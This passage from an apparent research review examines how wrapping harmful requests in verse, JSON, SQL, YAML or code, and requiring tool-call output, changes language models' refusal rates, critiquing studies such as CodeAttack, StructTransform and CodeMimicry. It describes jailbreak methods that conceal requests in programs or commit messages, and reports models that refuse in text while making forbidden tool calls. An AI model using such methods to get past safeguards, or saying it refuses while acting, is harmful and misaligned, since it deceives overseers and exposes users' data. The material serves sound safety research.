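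To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern, and trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40–51% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern left accuracy at 90–93%. Putting random words in the pattern lowered it to 13–24%, so the Paris example is not typical. The models relied heavily on grammar, but the sentence still had to make some sense. The artificial data tied each pattern to one type of fact much more strictly than ordinary text does.

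The refusal test used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 chat model and 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The researchers took phrases from two kinds of training exercise, maths and "chain-of-thought" tasks in which a model writes out its reasoning. They added each phrase before or after the request, then repeated the test with altered versions of the phrase. These are the refusal rates:

| Added phrase | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
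|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Original wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms, same grammar | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Opposites, same grammar | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words, same grammar | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The most striking result, the drop to 2.5%, is hard to attribute to grammar. If the sentence pattern were responsible, synonyms in the same pattern should have lowered refusals nearly as much, but they left the rate at 35.7%, so the particular words must have mattered. In the example that Shaib and colleagues describe, the reasoning phrase is itself an instruction to do a different writing task, and that demand could account for much of the drop. They also counted refusals, not harmful answers, and a model could do the new task without giving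 any harmful help.

The maths phrases raised the refusal rate in eight of ten cases. The summary row of the published table shows a rise from 39.9% to 65.2%, but mistakenly marks it with a downward arrow. The rise matters for the task-cue explanation. If an association with harmless work were enough to weaken refusal, both kinds of phrase should have lowered the rate, because maths exercises are as harmless as reasoning exercises.

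These patterns are all English sentences. YAML and JSON are more rigid and more closely tied to particular kinds of work, so a model could plausibly learn a similar association with them. This is an inference, and the maths results show that even the direction of the effect would be hard to predict.

### Harmful requests in verse

Verse is a useful comparison because it is an unusual form for a request but looks nothing like code. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into a poem using the same instructions. They sent each prose prompt and its verse version once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for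 verse, with increases in all twelve categories of harm.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the company.

| Company | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded slightly less often in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%), so "universal" in the title is too strong. A separate set of 20 handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap with other literary rewrites. Anthropic's models again had the lowest attack success rate, but at 16.7% it was well above their rate in the poetry test.

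In the poetry experiment, Bisconti and colleagues gave prose and verse the same number of attempts, and people checked a sample of the judges' decisions. The researchers did less to keep the request the same. They checked that each poem stayed in its original category of harm and discarded fewer than 1% of them, but a request can become vaguer or change within the same category. They also tested no harmless poems, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, was one of the models tested and served as one of three judges. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the decision to withhold the poems, which prevents outsiders from checking the requests in them.

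Despite these weaknesses, an increase of 35 percentage points shows that refusals can fall sharply without any code syntax, so a cue specific to programming can't explain the result. A broader version of the task-cue explanation might, because poems usually accompany harmless creative writing, as Bisconti and colleagues point out. However, almost any style could count as a cue in that sense, so the explanation would no longer predict which forms should weaken refusal most. Mismatched generalization fits the result more easily, because safety examples are mostly plain requests.

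A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), suggests that poems get past refusals by concealing harmful words. The researchers studied one model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. They added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts. Adding rhyme to refused prose prompts made 7 of 30 succeed, but in all seven the rhyme had forced them to replace an explicit harmful word with a milder one. Moving the harmful words from the prose into the poems changed the results, but exchanging neutral words did not.

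Thirty pairs on one model is a small test, and Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that several stylistic irregularities act together. But their result suggests that much of the apparent effect of verse may come from vocabulary. A JSON rewrite can change vocabulary too, and researchers who allow this can't attribute a drop in refusals to JSON.

### Documents and Markdown

In one experiment, Claude refused the fewest requests when documents were supplied as ordinary text. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) asked three commercial models to replace a name, a date or a diagnosis in doctors' notes. They supplied the same ten notes as images, as PDF files and as text inside the prompt, and made 2,100 requests to each model.

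| Model | Refused, image | Refused, PDF | Refused, text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 0% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tested every format with each of four phrasings. Claude's refusal rate varied only from 63.2% to 68.4% between phrasings, so for this model format mattered far more than wording. Concealment can't explain the effect of format, because the requests were legible in every format. Mismatched generalization doesn't fit well either, since safety training probably contains more plain text than PDF files, so plain text should have been the safest format.

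However, the three formats may not have been equally harmful. An altered image of a doctor's note is close to a usable forgery, whereas a few lines of altered text are not, and Claude may have responded to that difference. Yadav and Yadav also counted any response that declined the edit as a refusal, so a model that declined because it couldn't produce an edited image would have scored the same as one that declined because the edit was a forgery. They had no matching set of harmless documents, which would have helped to tell these cases apart.

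Adding structure to plain text does not reliably make models follow instructions better. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. The rules appeared as plain text, Markdown (which uses symbols to mark headings and lists), flowing prose or tables. No model showed a reliable benefit from Markdown over plain text. The clearest difference favored plain text, with one Qwen model following 4.8 percentage points fewer of the 160 rules when they were in Markdown.

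This is weak evidence against the apparent-authority explanation, because Markdown should have helped if an official-looking layout gave instructions more weight. But the rules were harmless, and Eliav did not test whether a model would follow them at the expense of its safety training. Averages can also hide large effects on individual models. At 80 rules, Gemini Flash's compliance was 10.7 percentage points lower with prose and 15.0 points lower with a table, while the other models barely changed. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found a similar spread on ordinary benchmarks, where the wrapper's effect ranged from almost nothing to more than the average score could explain. It also padded its wrappers to the same number of characters, which is sensible because JSON and XML make a prompt longer.

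### The missing test of JSON, YAML, XML and code

No published experiment appears to have put the same harmful requests into JSON, YAML, XML and code blocks, keeping them fully legible and otherwise unchanged, and compared the refusals with those for prose. Experiments with multiple-choice prompts, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), or with matched chat and tool requests study the form of the answer instead.

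Several studies come close to changing only the form of a request. Yoosuf and colleagues tested attacks in YAML and XML, but their prompts included long explanations of the syntax. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful prompts to eight models with and without known attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, and "Wrappers and Schemas" was one of the two most successful categories. The comparison is matched, but the researchers chose each attack's settings because they had worked on earlier prompts, and they keep the attacks secret. The result shows that such attacks work, but not how much the format contributes.

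*ToolHazard* (2026) compared JSON and YAML with free text under identical settings and found free text more dangerous, but the experiment tested prompt injection through tool output, not jailbreaks. The paper suggests that JSON and YAML mark the text as data, which makes a model less likely to obey it. For the same reason, a harmful request in JSON might be less effective as a jailbreak, unless other instructions tell the model to act on the data.

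The missing test could take much of its design from an experiment with harmless prompts. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave every model the same prompts and changed only one added clause, which asked for the answer in JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or square brackets. The brackets served as a control because they add structure without being a data format. A test of refusals could instead vary the format of the request. For the bread model, it would put the complete sentence asking for a white loaf in each format, ask for an ordinary paragraph in reply, and include requests for soup that the model should always answer.

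If the model refused the request in prose and as a bracketed sentence but answered it in JSON, the data format would be responsible. If brackets lowered refusals as much as JSON did, any unusual format might have the same effect. If refusals fell only in code blocks, that would point to the model treating the request as a programming task. If the model refused equally often in every format, most of the effect reported in attack studies would have to come from changes other than syntax.

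## Attack studies using code, JSON, YAML and SQL

The largest reported drops in refusal come from attack studies. CodeAttack (2024), StructTransform (2025) and CodeMimicry (September 2026) rely on structured formats. All three report very high success rates, but they changed several things besides the syntax, and two allowed repeated attempts. Their comparisons between versions of the same attack are often more informative than these success rates.

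### How the three attacks differ

The harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

| | Ren and colleagues | Yoosuf and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the prompt | Unfinished program | JSON, SQL and six other syntaxes | Unfinished program |
| Writer of the prompt | Fixed template | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek-R1, plus fixed instructions |
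| Requests | 520 (AdvBench) | 159 (HarmBench) | 50 (AdvBench) and 70 (HarmBench) |
| Attempts per request | 1 | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
| Judge of success | GPT-4 | A Llama 2 model trained for HarmBench | GPT-5-chat |

Ren and colleagues put every request into the same template. Yoosuf and colleagues had a language model write a new version of the request for each attempt. In CodeMimicry, the attacking model wrote a program around the request and, if the attempt failed, revised the program after receiving the target model's answer and the score for that attempt. Both later studies ran the target models at their least random setting, so their attempts differed mainly because the attacking model kept producing new text.

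### An 80% success rate that fell to 28%

Ren and colleagues report that CodeAttack got past the safeguards of all eight models they tested more than 80% of the time. It succeeded on 80% and 81% of requests to two 2023 versions of GPT-4, and on 84% of requests to Claude-2. Each figure is for whichever of three encodings of the request worked best on that model. No single encoding reached 80% on all eight models. The one that worked best on GPT-4 and Claude-2 succeeded on only 54% of requests to the smaller Llama 2 model.

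The attack was much less successful on newer models. When Liang and colleagues reran it in 2026 on eight models from 2024 and 2025, it succeeded on an average of 28% of 50 AdvBench requests. The rate was 62% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for GPT-5-chat and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average on HarmBench requests was 20%.

Some of the fall may come from stricter judging, because Liang and colleagues counted an answer only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 10. But other attacks did well under the same judge. CodeChameleon, a code-based attack from 2024 that also encrypts the request, succeeded on 85% of requests on average and on 70% for Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models were therefore better at resisting one published template, but still not reliably safe when harmful requests arrived as code.

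Published success rates are also hard to reproduce. Maple and colleagues could not match the original figures for some of the attacks in their benchmark. They suggest that papers define success differently, that older models were easier to attack, and that an attack tuned to one model may not transfer to others. They sent each attack prompt once, with no revision after a failure. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the transformed prompts. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers more often under attack, by about 21 percentage points on average. These results cover role-play and other attacks as well as structured formats.

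### SQL, JSON and less common formats

Yoosuf and colleagues found very different results for SQL and JSON on the two commercial models below, GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). They tried each prose request once and each JSON or SQL version up to ten times.

| Model | Measure | Prose | JSON | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Attack success rate | 7.6% | 62.3% | 96.2% |
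| GPT-4o | Refusal rate | 88.7% | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 81.0% | 7.9% |

On two Llama models, by contrast, JSON and SQL were about equally effective, with success rates between 77% and 87%. Yoosuf and colleagues attribute JSON's weaker results on GPT-4o and Claude to safety training that already includes JSON. They conclude that such training doesn't necessarily carry over to a very different syntax such as SQL.

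They then tested four more formats on Claude alone: Cypher, Protocol Buffers (Protobuf), YAML and XML. Claude had proposed and ranked the candidates. Cypher is a query language for databases of linked items, and Protobuf is a format for exchanging data between programs. The YAML version was a syntax tree, which is more elaborate than an ordinary settings file, and the XML version was a schema. In the "direct" condition, the attack only rewrote the request in the new format. The "combined" condition added role-play and encoded text.

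| Format | Success, direct | Refusals, direct | Success, combined | Refusals, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher | 82.4% | 20.0% | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| Protobuf | 27.7% | 57.2% | 69.8% | 2.3% |
| XML Schema | 14.5% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 16.5% |
| YAML | 12.6% | 56.7% | 39.0% | 56.7% |

The identical refusal rates for YAML may be a coincidence or a copying error. The direct condition is the better guide to the effect of format. In that condition, prompts in the two query languages succeeded on more than 80% of requests, while prompts in each data format succeeded on less than 30%. A general weakness to structured text would not produce such a wide gap.

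Safety training that included JSON may not be the only reason JSON did badly, because YAML and XML are rarer in jailbreak collections and did slightly worse. Refusals learned from JSON may carry over to other data formats, which resemble it more than SQL does. Or SQL may have done better because a query implies the task of producing a table of results. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

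Yoosuf and colleagues also had language models invent two syntaxes, Sylph and Symlogix, and included a definition of the syntax in each prompt. On Claude, these syntaxes succeeded on 9.4% and 23.3% of requests in the direct condition, and on 48.4% and 61.6% in the combined condition. These rates are much lower than the success of up to 97% on Claude that they claim for new syntaxes in their introduction. The 97% matches the combined result for Cypher, which is an existing language. On the larger Llama model, the invented syntaxes did about as well as JSON and SQL, with direct success rates of 71.1% and 85.5%. Llama's refusals therefore weakened even when the syntax was new to it, whereas on Claude the invented syntaxes were far less effective than SQL.

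Adding role-play and encoding to a prompt can matter more than its format. On Claude, adding both raised the success rate of JSON prompts from 17.0% to 93.7%. On the larger Llama model, the format mattered more. Prose prompts with both additions succeeded 36% of the time, while JSON prompts with neither succeeded 78.6% of the time. Adding only role-play to the JSON prompts barely changed the rate (78.5%), and adding only encoding raised it to 91%.

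### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack with a modest chance of success on each attempt can reach a very high success rate over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

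The formula assumes that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. An average across requests can hide large differences between them. If a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80, the average success rate per attempt is 20%, and making ten attempts at each request still gets answers to only 20% of them. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the average is the same, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds for about 89% of requests.

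Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the success rate for a single answer from Llama 2 models stayed near 20% across most settings. But as they made the answers more random, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance, enough that one of 49 attempts could succeed.

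A plain request can succeed if someone sends it often enough. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model in their original wording. None succeeded with one answer each, but with 100 answers each, a judge model counted a success for 50% of the requests. In a similar test with 160 requests and highly random sampling, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% with 50 answers each, while an earlier study had measured 31% on the same requests with one answer each. The judges differed, and some of the requests were not really harmful, but the increase is large. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any attack using repeated attempts should have to beat plain requests repeated as often.

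StructTransform doesn't compare its attacks with ten rewrites of each request in ordinary prose, which would have been a fair baseline because repeating the same prose would have changed little at the least random setting. Yoosuf and colleagues ran a separate benchmark in which each of eight attacks, some with encoding and role-play, had one attempt per request. On Claude, the eight attacks succeeded on 57% of requests on average, but at least one of them succeeded on every request. With eight independent attempts at a 57% chance each, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, so repetition alone would produce roughly the same result. On OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the first attack succeeded on 46.5% of requests, and trying three more attacks on the requests that had failed raised the total to 77.9%.

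Refusal rates largely avoid this problem because they count prompts instead of requests. If a model refuses 8% of prompts, it should still refuse about 8% when sent ten times as many. Stopping after a success distorts the rate slightly because difficult requests then contribute more prompts than easy ones, but this should normally raise the refusal rate. Extra attempts therefore can't explain why Claude's refusal rate fell from 99.4% in prose to 7.9% in SQL.

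An attack can succeed on most requests even when the model refuses most of its prompts. PAIR uses one language model to keep rewriting a request in ordinary prose until another model answers it. In Yoosuf and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 77.3% of requests to a small Llama model, although the model refused 73.1% of the prompts. The model refused 79.2% of the original requests, so most of PAIR's success came from repeated attempts. The same model refused none of the SQL prompts.

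A prompt that avoids a refusal may still fail to produce a harmful answer. Yoosuf and colleagues don't report success per prompt, but their other figures allow a rough estimate, assuming they stopped at the first success and otherwise used all ten attempts. By this estimate, about a quarter of the SQL prompts to Claude produced a harmful answer, 8% produced a refusal, and about two-thirds produced neither. For GPT-4o, about 12% of JSON prompts produced a harmful answer, compared with 7.6% of prose prompts. These estimates understate the chance of success on a first attempt, because every failed request contributes ten prompts. Even so, the increase from 7.6% to 62.3% exaggerates the effect of changing a single prompt to JSON.

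Repetition explains less of CodeMimicry's result. Liang and colleagues report an average success rate of 96.25% across eight models, and 75.5% on the first attempt. A second attempt raised the rate to 88.2%, below the 94% expected if it had been as effective as the first, so the remaining requests were evidently harder. The third, fourth and fifth attempts added only 2 to 3 percentage points each.

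### Instructions that discourage refusal

Most of CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o depended on the instructions that accompanied its code. Liang and colleagues compared five versions of the prompt on 50 requests, changing the instructions while still using generated code.

| Instructions accompanying the code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 90% |
| Full instructions, reworded | 72% |
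| A short request to complete the code | 40% |
| None | 36% |
| Full instructions without the wording that discourages refusal | 32% |

Removing the wording that discouraged refusal reduced the number of successful requests from 45 to 16. The remaining instructions did no better than the code alone, which succeeded on 18. With only 50 requests, the differences between the last three rows are too small to interpret. Liang and colleagues suggest that the full instructions work partly by setting up a code-completion task, but if that were a large part of the effect, the instructions without the wording that discouraged refusal should have done clearly better than the code alone.

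These results support the output-demand explanation for much of CodeMimicry's success on GPT-4o. They don't show that the code was unnecessary, because the researchers never tested the full instructions with an ordinary prose request. Wei and colleagues found that prohibiting refusals can weaken the original GPT-4's refusals of prose requests too. Code might strengthen such rules, but testing this would require comparing prose and code prompts with the same instructions.

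On GPT-4o, CodeMimicry's code without its instructions did about as well as PAIR, a persistent attack in prose. The code alone succeeded on 36% of requests, and PAIR succeeded on 32% of the same requests when Liang and colleagues gave it five attempts and used DeepSeek-R1 as the attacking model. The code probably had the same limit on attempts, since the full version of CodeMimicry matched its result in the main experiment. The comparison may differ on other models. On Claude Sonnet 4, PAIR never succeeded and the full version of CodeMimicry succeeded on 90% of requests, but the researchers didn't test the code without its instructions on that model.

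Ren and colleagues tested code against prose instructions more directly. They kept the harmful request as a readable string and replaced other parts of their template, one at a time, with comments in plain English. When a comment told the model how to recover the task, success fell from 24% to 2% on Claude-2 and from 12% to 2% on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. When a comment asking for the answer replaced the empty list that the model had to fill, success was 10% on Claude-2 and 6% on GPT-4. The list had a larger effect on Claude-1, where success was 92% with the list and 42% with the comment. This again suggests that the form of the required answer affects whether the attack succeeds.

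With the comments, GPT-4 and Claude-2 often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one and completed that instead of refusing. They may have been avoiding the harmful request or had more trouble identifying it, so the lower success rate doesn't directly measure refusal.

Ren and colleagues placed harmless code before harmful prompts, a test that bears on the task-cue explanation. Adding a sorting program raised CodeAttack's success rate from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. But when the harmful request was in ordinary prose, adding the program left the success rate at 0% on both models. At least for these models and 50 requests, the added code weakened refusal only when the request itself was part of a coding task.

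### Concealment, attacking models and judges

All three attacks could make harmful intent harder to recognise. CodeMimicry is designed to do this, using DeepSeek-R1 to spread the request across names and comments in a harmless-looking program. In the bread recipe example, this would be like replacing "white loaf" with a technical description as well as changing the prose to Python. A model could fail to recognise the request because of either the new wording or the new format. Liang and colleagues found that the internal activations for successful prompts resembled those for harmless code, which is compatible with both concealment and mismatched generalization.

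Results also depend on the model that writes the attack prompts. Poorly written prompts can make a format look safe, while a more capable model can improve the disguise or change what the prompt asks for. When attacks that combined several techniques failed, Yoosuf and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3's rewriting was usually the main problem. After they wrote more expressive templates by hand, the target models gave harmful answers. The low success rate for YAML may therefore partly reflect poorly written YAML. In CodeMimicry, changing the attacking model from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 90% to 78%.

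Liang and colleagues compared CodeMimicry with PAIR, using DeepSeek-R1 as the attacking model and allowing up to five attempts for both. Across the eight target models, CodeMimicry succeeded on 96% of requests and PAIR on 34%. The gap was small on Llama 3.3 70B (98% against 90%) and largest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (100% against 4%). CodeMimicry's instructions and concealment also differed from PAIR's, so the 62-point gap does not measure the effect of code syntax alone.

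An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translated requests into less common languages. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, while a language model that also assessed the content counted 2.7%. Many answers had only translated the request back into English. A structured prompt can also fail without a refusal if the model explains a query or returns an empty function. Repeated attempts increase the error because they give a judge more opportunities to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

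Judges also make different errors on different kinds of answer. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can create a false difference. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × α) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

Suppose half of the answers are harmful in both prose and SQL. If a judge catches 90% of the harmful SQL answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate for SQL would be 60%. If the same judge catches 76% of the harmful prose answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate for prose would be 46%. SQL would appear more dangerous even though the judge is right 80% of the time in each format.

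The three studies checked their judges against people, but not separately for each format. Ren and colleagues found 95% agreement between GPT-4 and human reviewers. Yoosuf and colleagues had two people review 100 outputs and found significant agreement. In Liang and colleagues' test, GPT-5-chat agreed with four specialists about 90% of the time, but the 300 examples came from an earlier study, so its accuracy on completed code is uncertain. GPT-5-chat also judged its own answers, because it was one of the models under attack.

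Maple and colleagues used a judge designed to decode unusual formats, but when checked against human labels, it missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Encoded answers and narratives were particularly hard to assess, for people as well as for the judge. With error rates this high, a difference of a few percentage points between formats would be hard to trust. The much larger gap between SQL and JSON on Claude is harder to attribute to the judge, especially since a separate model trained to recognise refusals also showed a large difference.

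### Rare programming languages

Ren and colleagues argue that refusals weaken more in rare programming languages. Their clearest example is the switch from Python to Go on Claude-2, mentioned earlier. For the full test, they had GPT-4 translate their Python template into C++ and Go, kept the harmful request as a readable string, and measured success on 50 requests.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
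| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude-1 | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 answered so many requests in Python that switching to another language could hardly increase the rate. GPT-4's results fit the argument about rarity, because Go was clearly more effective than the two common languages. Claude-2's results fit less well. C++ was almost as effective as Go and three times as effective as Python, but Ren and colleagues describe it as a popular language, so rarity can't explain its advantage over Python. GPT-4's translations may have changed something besides the language, or Claude-2 may have had more safety training on Python.

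Liang and colleagues got nearly identical results in Python, Julia, Go and Java, but their attack succeeded almost every time in all four. The two studies therefore leave open whether the choice of programming language matters. A better comparison would use a model that refuses about half of the Python prompts, and would count refusals on a single attempt.

### Models specialised for code

Training a model on more code might make code attacks more effective by strengthening its tendency to complete programs. Ren and colleagues compared Llama-2-70b with CodeLlama-70b, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. When the harmful request was a readable string, CodeAttack succeeded on 40% of requests to Llama 2 and 93% of those to CodeLlama. When the words of the request were in a list, the rates were 90% and 93%, so code training was associated with a large increase only where Llama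 2 still refused often.

Ouyang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, found the opposite pattern with an attack called CodeJailbreaker. The attack moves the description of a malicious program out of the main instruction and into a commit message, the note a programmer writes to explain a change. They tested five general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two code models, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. They asked the models to write a whole program, complete a function or fill in a missing block of code.

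Ouyang and colleagues used two measures of success. The first counts any attempt to follow the request, even if the result is useless. The second requires code that matches the malicious purpose. These are the averages for each group of models:

| Task | Attempted, general | Attempted, code-specialised | Matching code, general | Matching code, code-specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 88.1% | 56.6% | 76.6% | 35.2% |
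| Function | 97.2% | 79.2% | 90.6% | 63.9% |
| Missing block | 99.7% | 94.5% | 81.9% | 72.7% |

The specialised models resisted better on the first two tasks, but the gap nearly disappeared when the task was only to fill in a missing block. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers may have given these models special safety training for writing whole programs. The models often began as if they would comply and then left the function empty. On the whole-program task, the two specialised models did this 97 times, compared with 16 times for the five general models combined.

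An empty function could be a learned safeguard or a sign that the model couldn't write the program. The specialised models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the general ones were probably far larger, so ability may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because Llama-2-70b and CodeLlama-70b have the same size and origin. But CodeLlama's extra training may have changed its safety behaviour in other ways, so we can't conclude even from this pair that learning more code was the cause.

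Ouyang and colleagues also tested direct requests, which didn't hide the malicious purpose in a commit message. Across all seven models, the average attack success rate was 49.4% for whole programs, 75.4% for functions and 96.2% for missing blocks. Refusals almost disappeared when most of a program was already present, even though the purpose was explicit. This fits the task-cue and output-demand explanations better than concealment. But the three tasks used different sets of requests (182 whole programs, 36 functions and 64 blocks), so some of the difference may come from what the models had to write. *Willing but Unable* found the reverse for one small model, which refused more often when the surrounding program was longer.

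## Refusals when the output is a tool call or a fixed schema

Models normally refuse in sentences, but many applications need output that a program can read, such as a tool call or a form with fixed fields. The attack studies suggested that the required format of an answer can matter as much as the syntax of the request. Tool calls make the effect of the answer's format easier to study, because the user can ask in plain English while the model answers in a structured format.

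### From a weather question to a tool call

A tool call is a structured message by which a model asks a program to act, usually a function name with arguments. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about the weather. The developer writes a function that looks up the temperature in a city and gives the model a description of it in JSON, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it needs. When a user asks how warm it is in Paris, the model writes:

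```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
```

In a tool call, the model writes a message requesting a function but does not run the code itself, according to OpenAI's *function calling* guide. The application reads the message, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes an ordinary sentence for the user.

A written refusal doesn't necessarily stop a tool call, because one response can contain both a message for the user and a tool call, and the application handles them separately. If the model wrote "I can't look that up" and also produced the call above, the application would still look up the temperature unless the developer had programmed it to check the message first. The developer can also control whether the model calls a tool. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents a setting that lets the model choose, forbids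 calls, or requires at least one.

### Refusing in the text and calling the tool

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models do both. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other models as assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five mock tools that returned invented data. In every field, seven scenarios involved a forbidden request and two involved a permitted one. They also varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the wording and the monitoring, and repeated each combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable runs.

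A program used fixed rules to judge whether a call was forbidden, based on which tool the model had called and, in two fields, which arguments it had supplied. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs with permitted requests, and most of these errors were in DeepSeek's runs. Another program searched the model's final message for refusal language.

Cartagena and Teixeira count a run as a GAP case when both of these are true:

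- the final message refuses and reveals none of the personal data planted in the tools
- the model attempted at least one forbidden call

The GAP rate is the share of all runs that meet both conditions. The table gives the results for the forbidden requests under a neutral system prompt. Its last column covers runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its message.

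| Model | Forbidden call attempted | GAP | Data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 21% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 4% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 8% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 7% | 57% |

A low GAP rate does not mean that a model is safe, because a model that made every forbidden call and never refused would score 0%. GLM-4.7's GAP rate was a third of GPT-5.2's, but GLM-4.7 attempted forbidden calls and revealed personal data more often.

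Looking only at runs that contain a written refusal better shows how far such refusals can be trusted. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden tool call. The figure was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, 219 GAP cases remained across the six models.

Claude's good results came mostly from not using tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. For every model, including Claude, 76% to 89% of the runs with a tool call included a forbidden one.

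Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but their program scored only the final message, which the model wrote after its last call. A model could have fetched the records, recognised the problem and then refused to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, and argue that the query is already a violation because a real system would have acted on it. That is a good reason to count such runs as security failures, but the runs are weaker evidence that a model judged a request to be harmful and acted on it anyway.

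*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows the timing more clearly. Seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters received 296 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Each request included the address of a relevant web page, and the models could decide whether to fetch it. Of the tool calls they made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn, so the refusal was probably not a reaction to the page's contents. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

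Fetching a page is less serious than exporting patient records, and it can serve a harmless purpose, such as checking whether the page is dangerous. Nawal and colleagues therefore also judged whether the models' answers were harmful. On average across the models, 74.5% of the calls led to a harmful answer. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it gave harmful answers to most of the others using what it had learned in training.

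### The same request in chat and with tools

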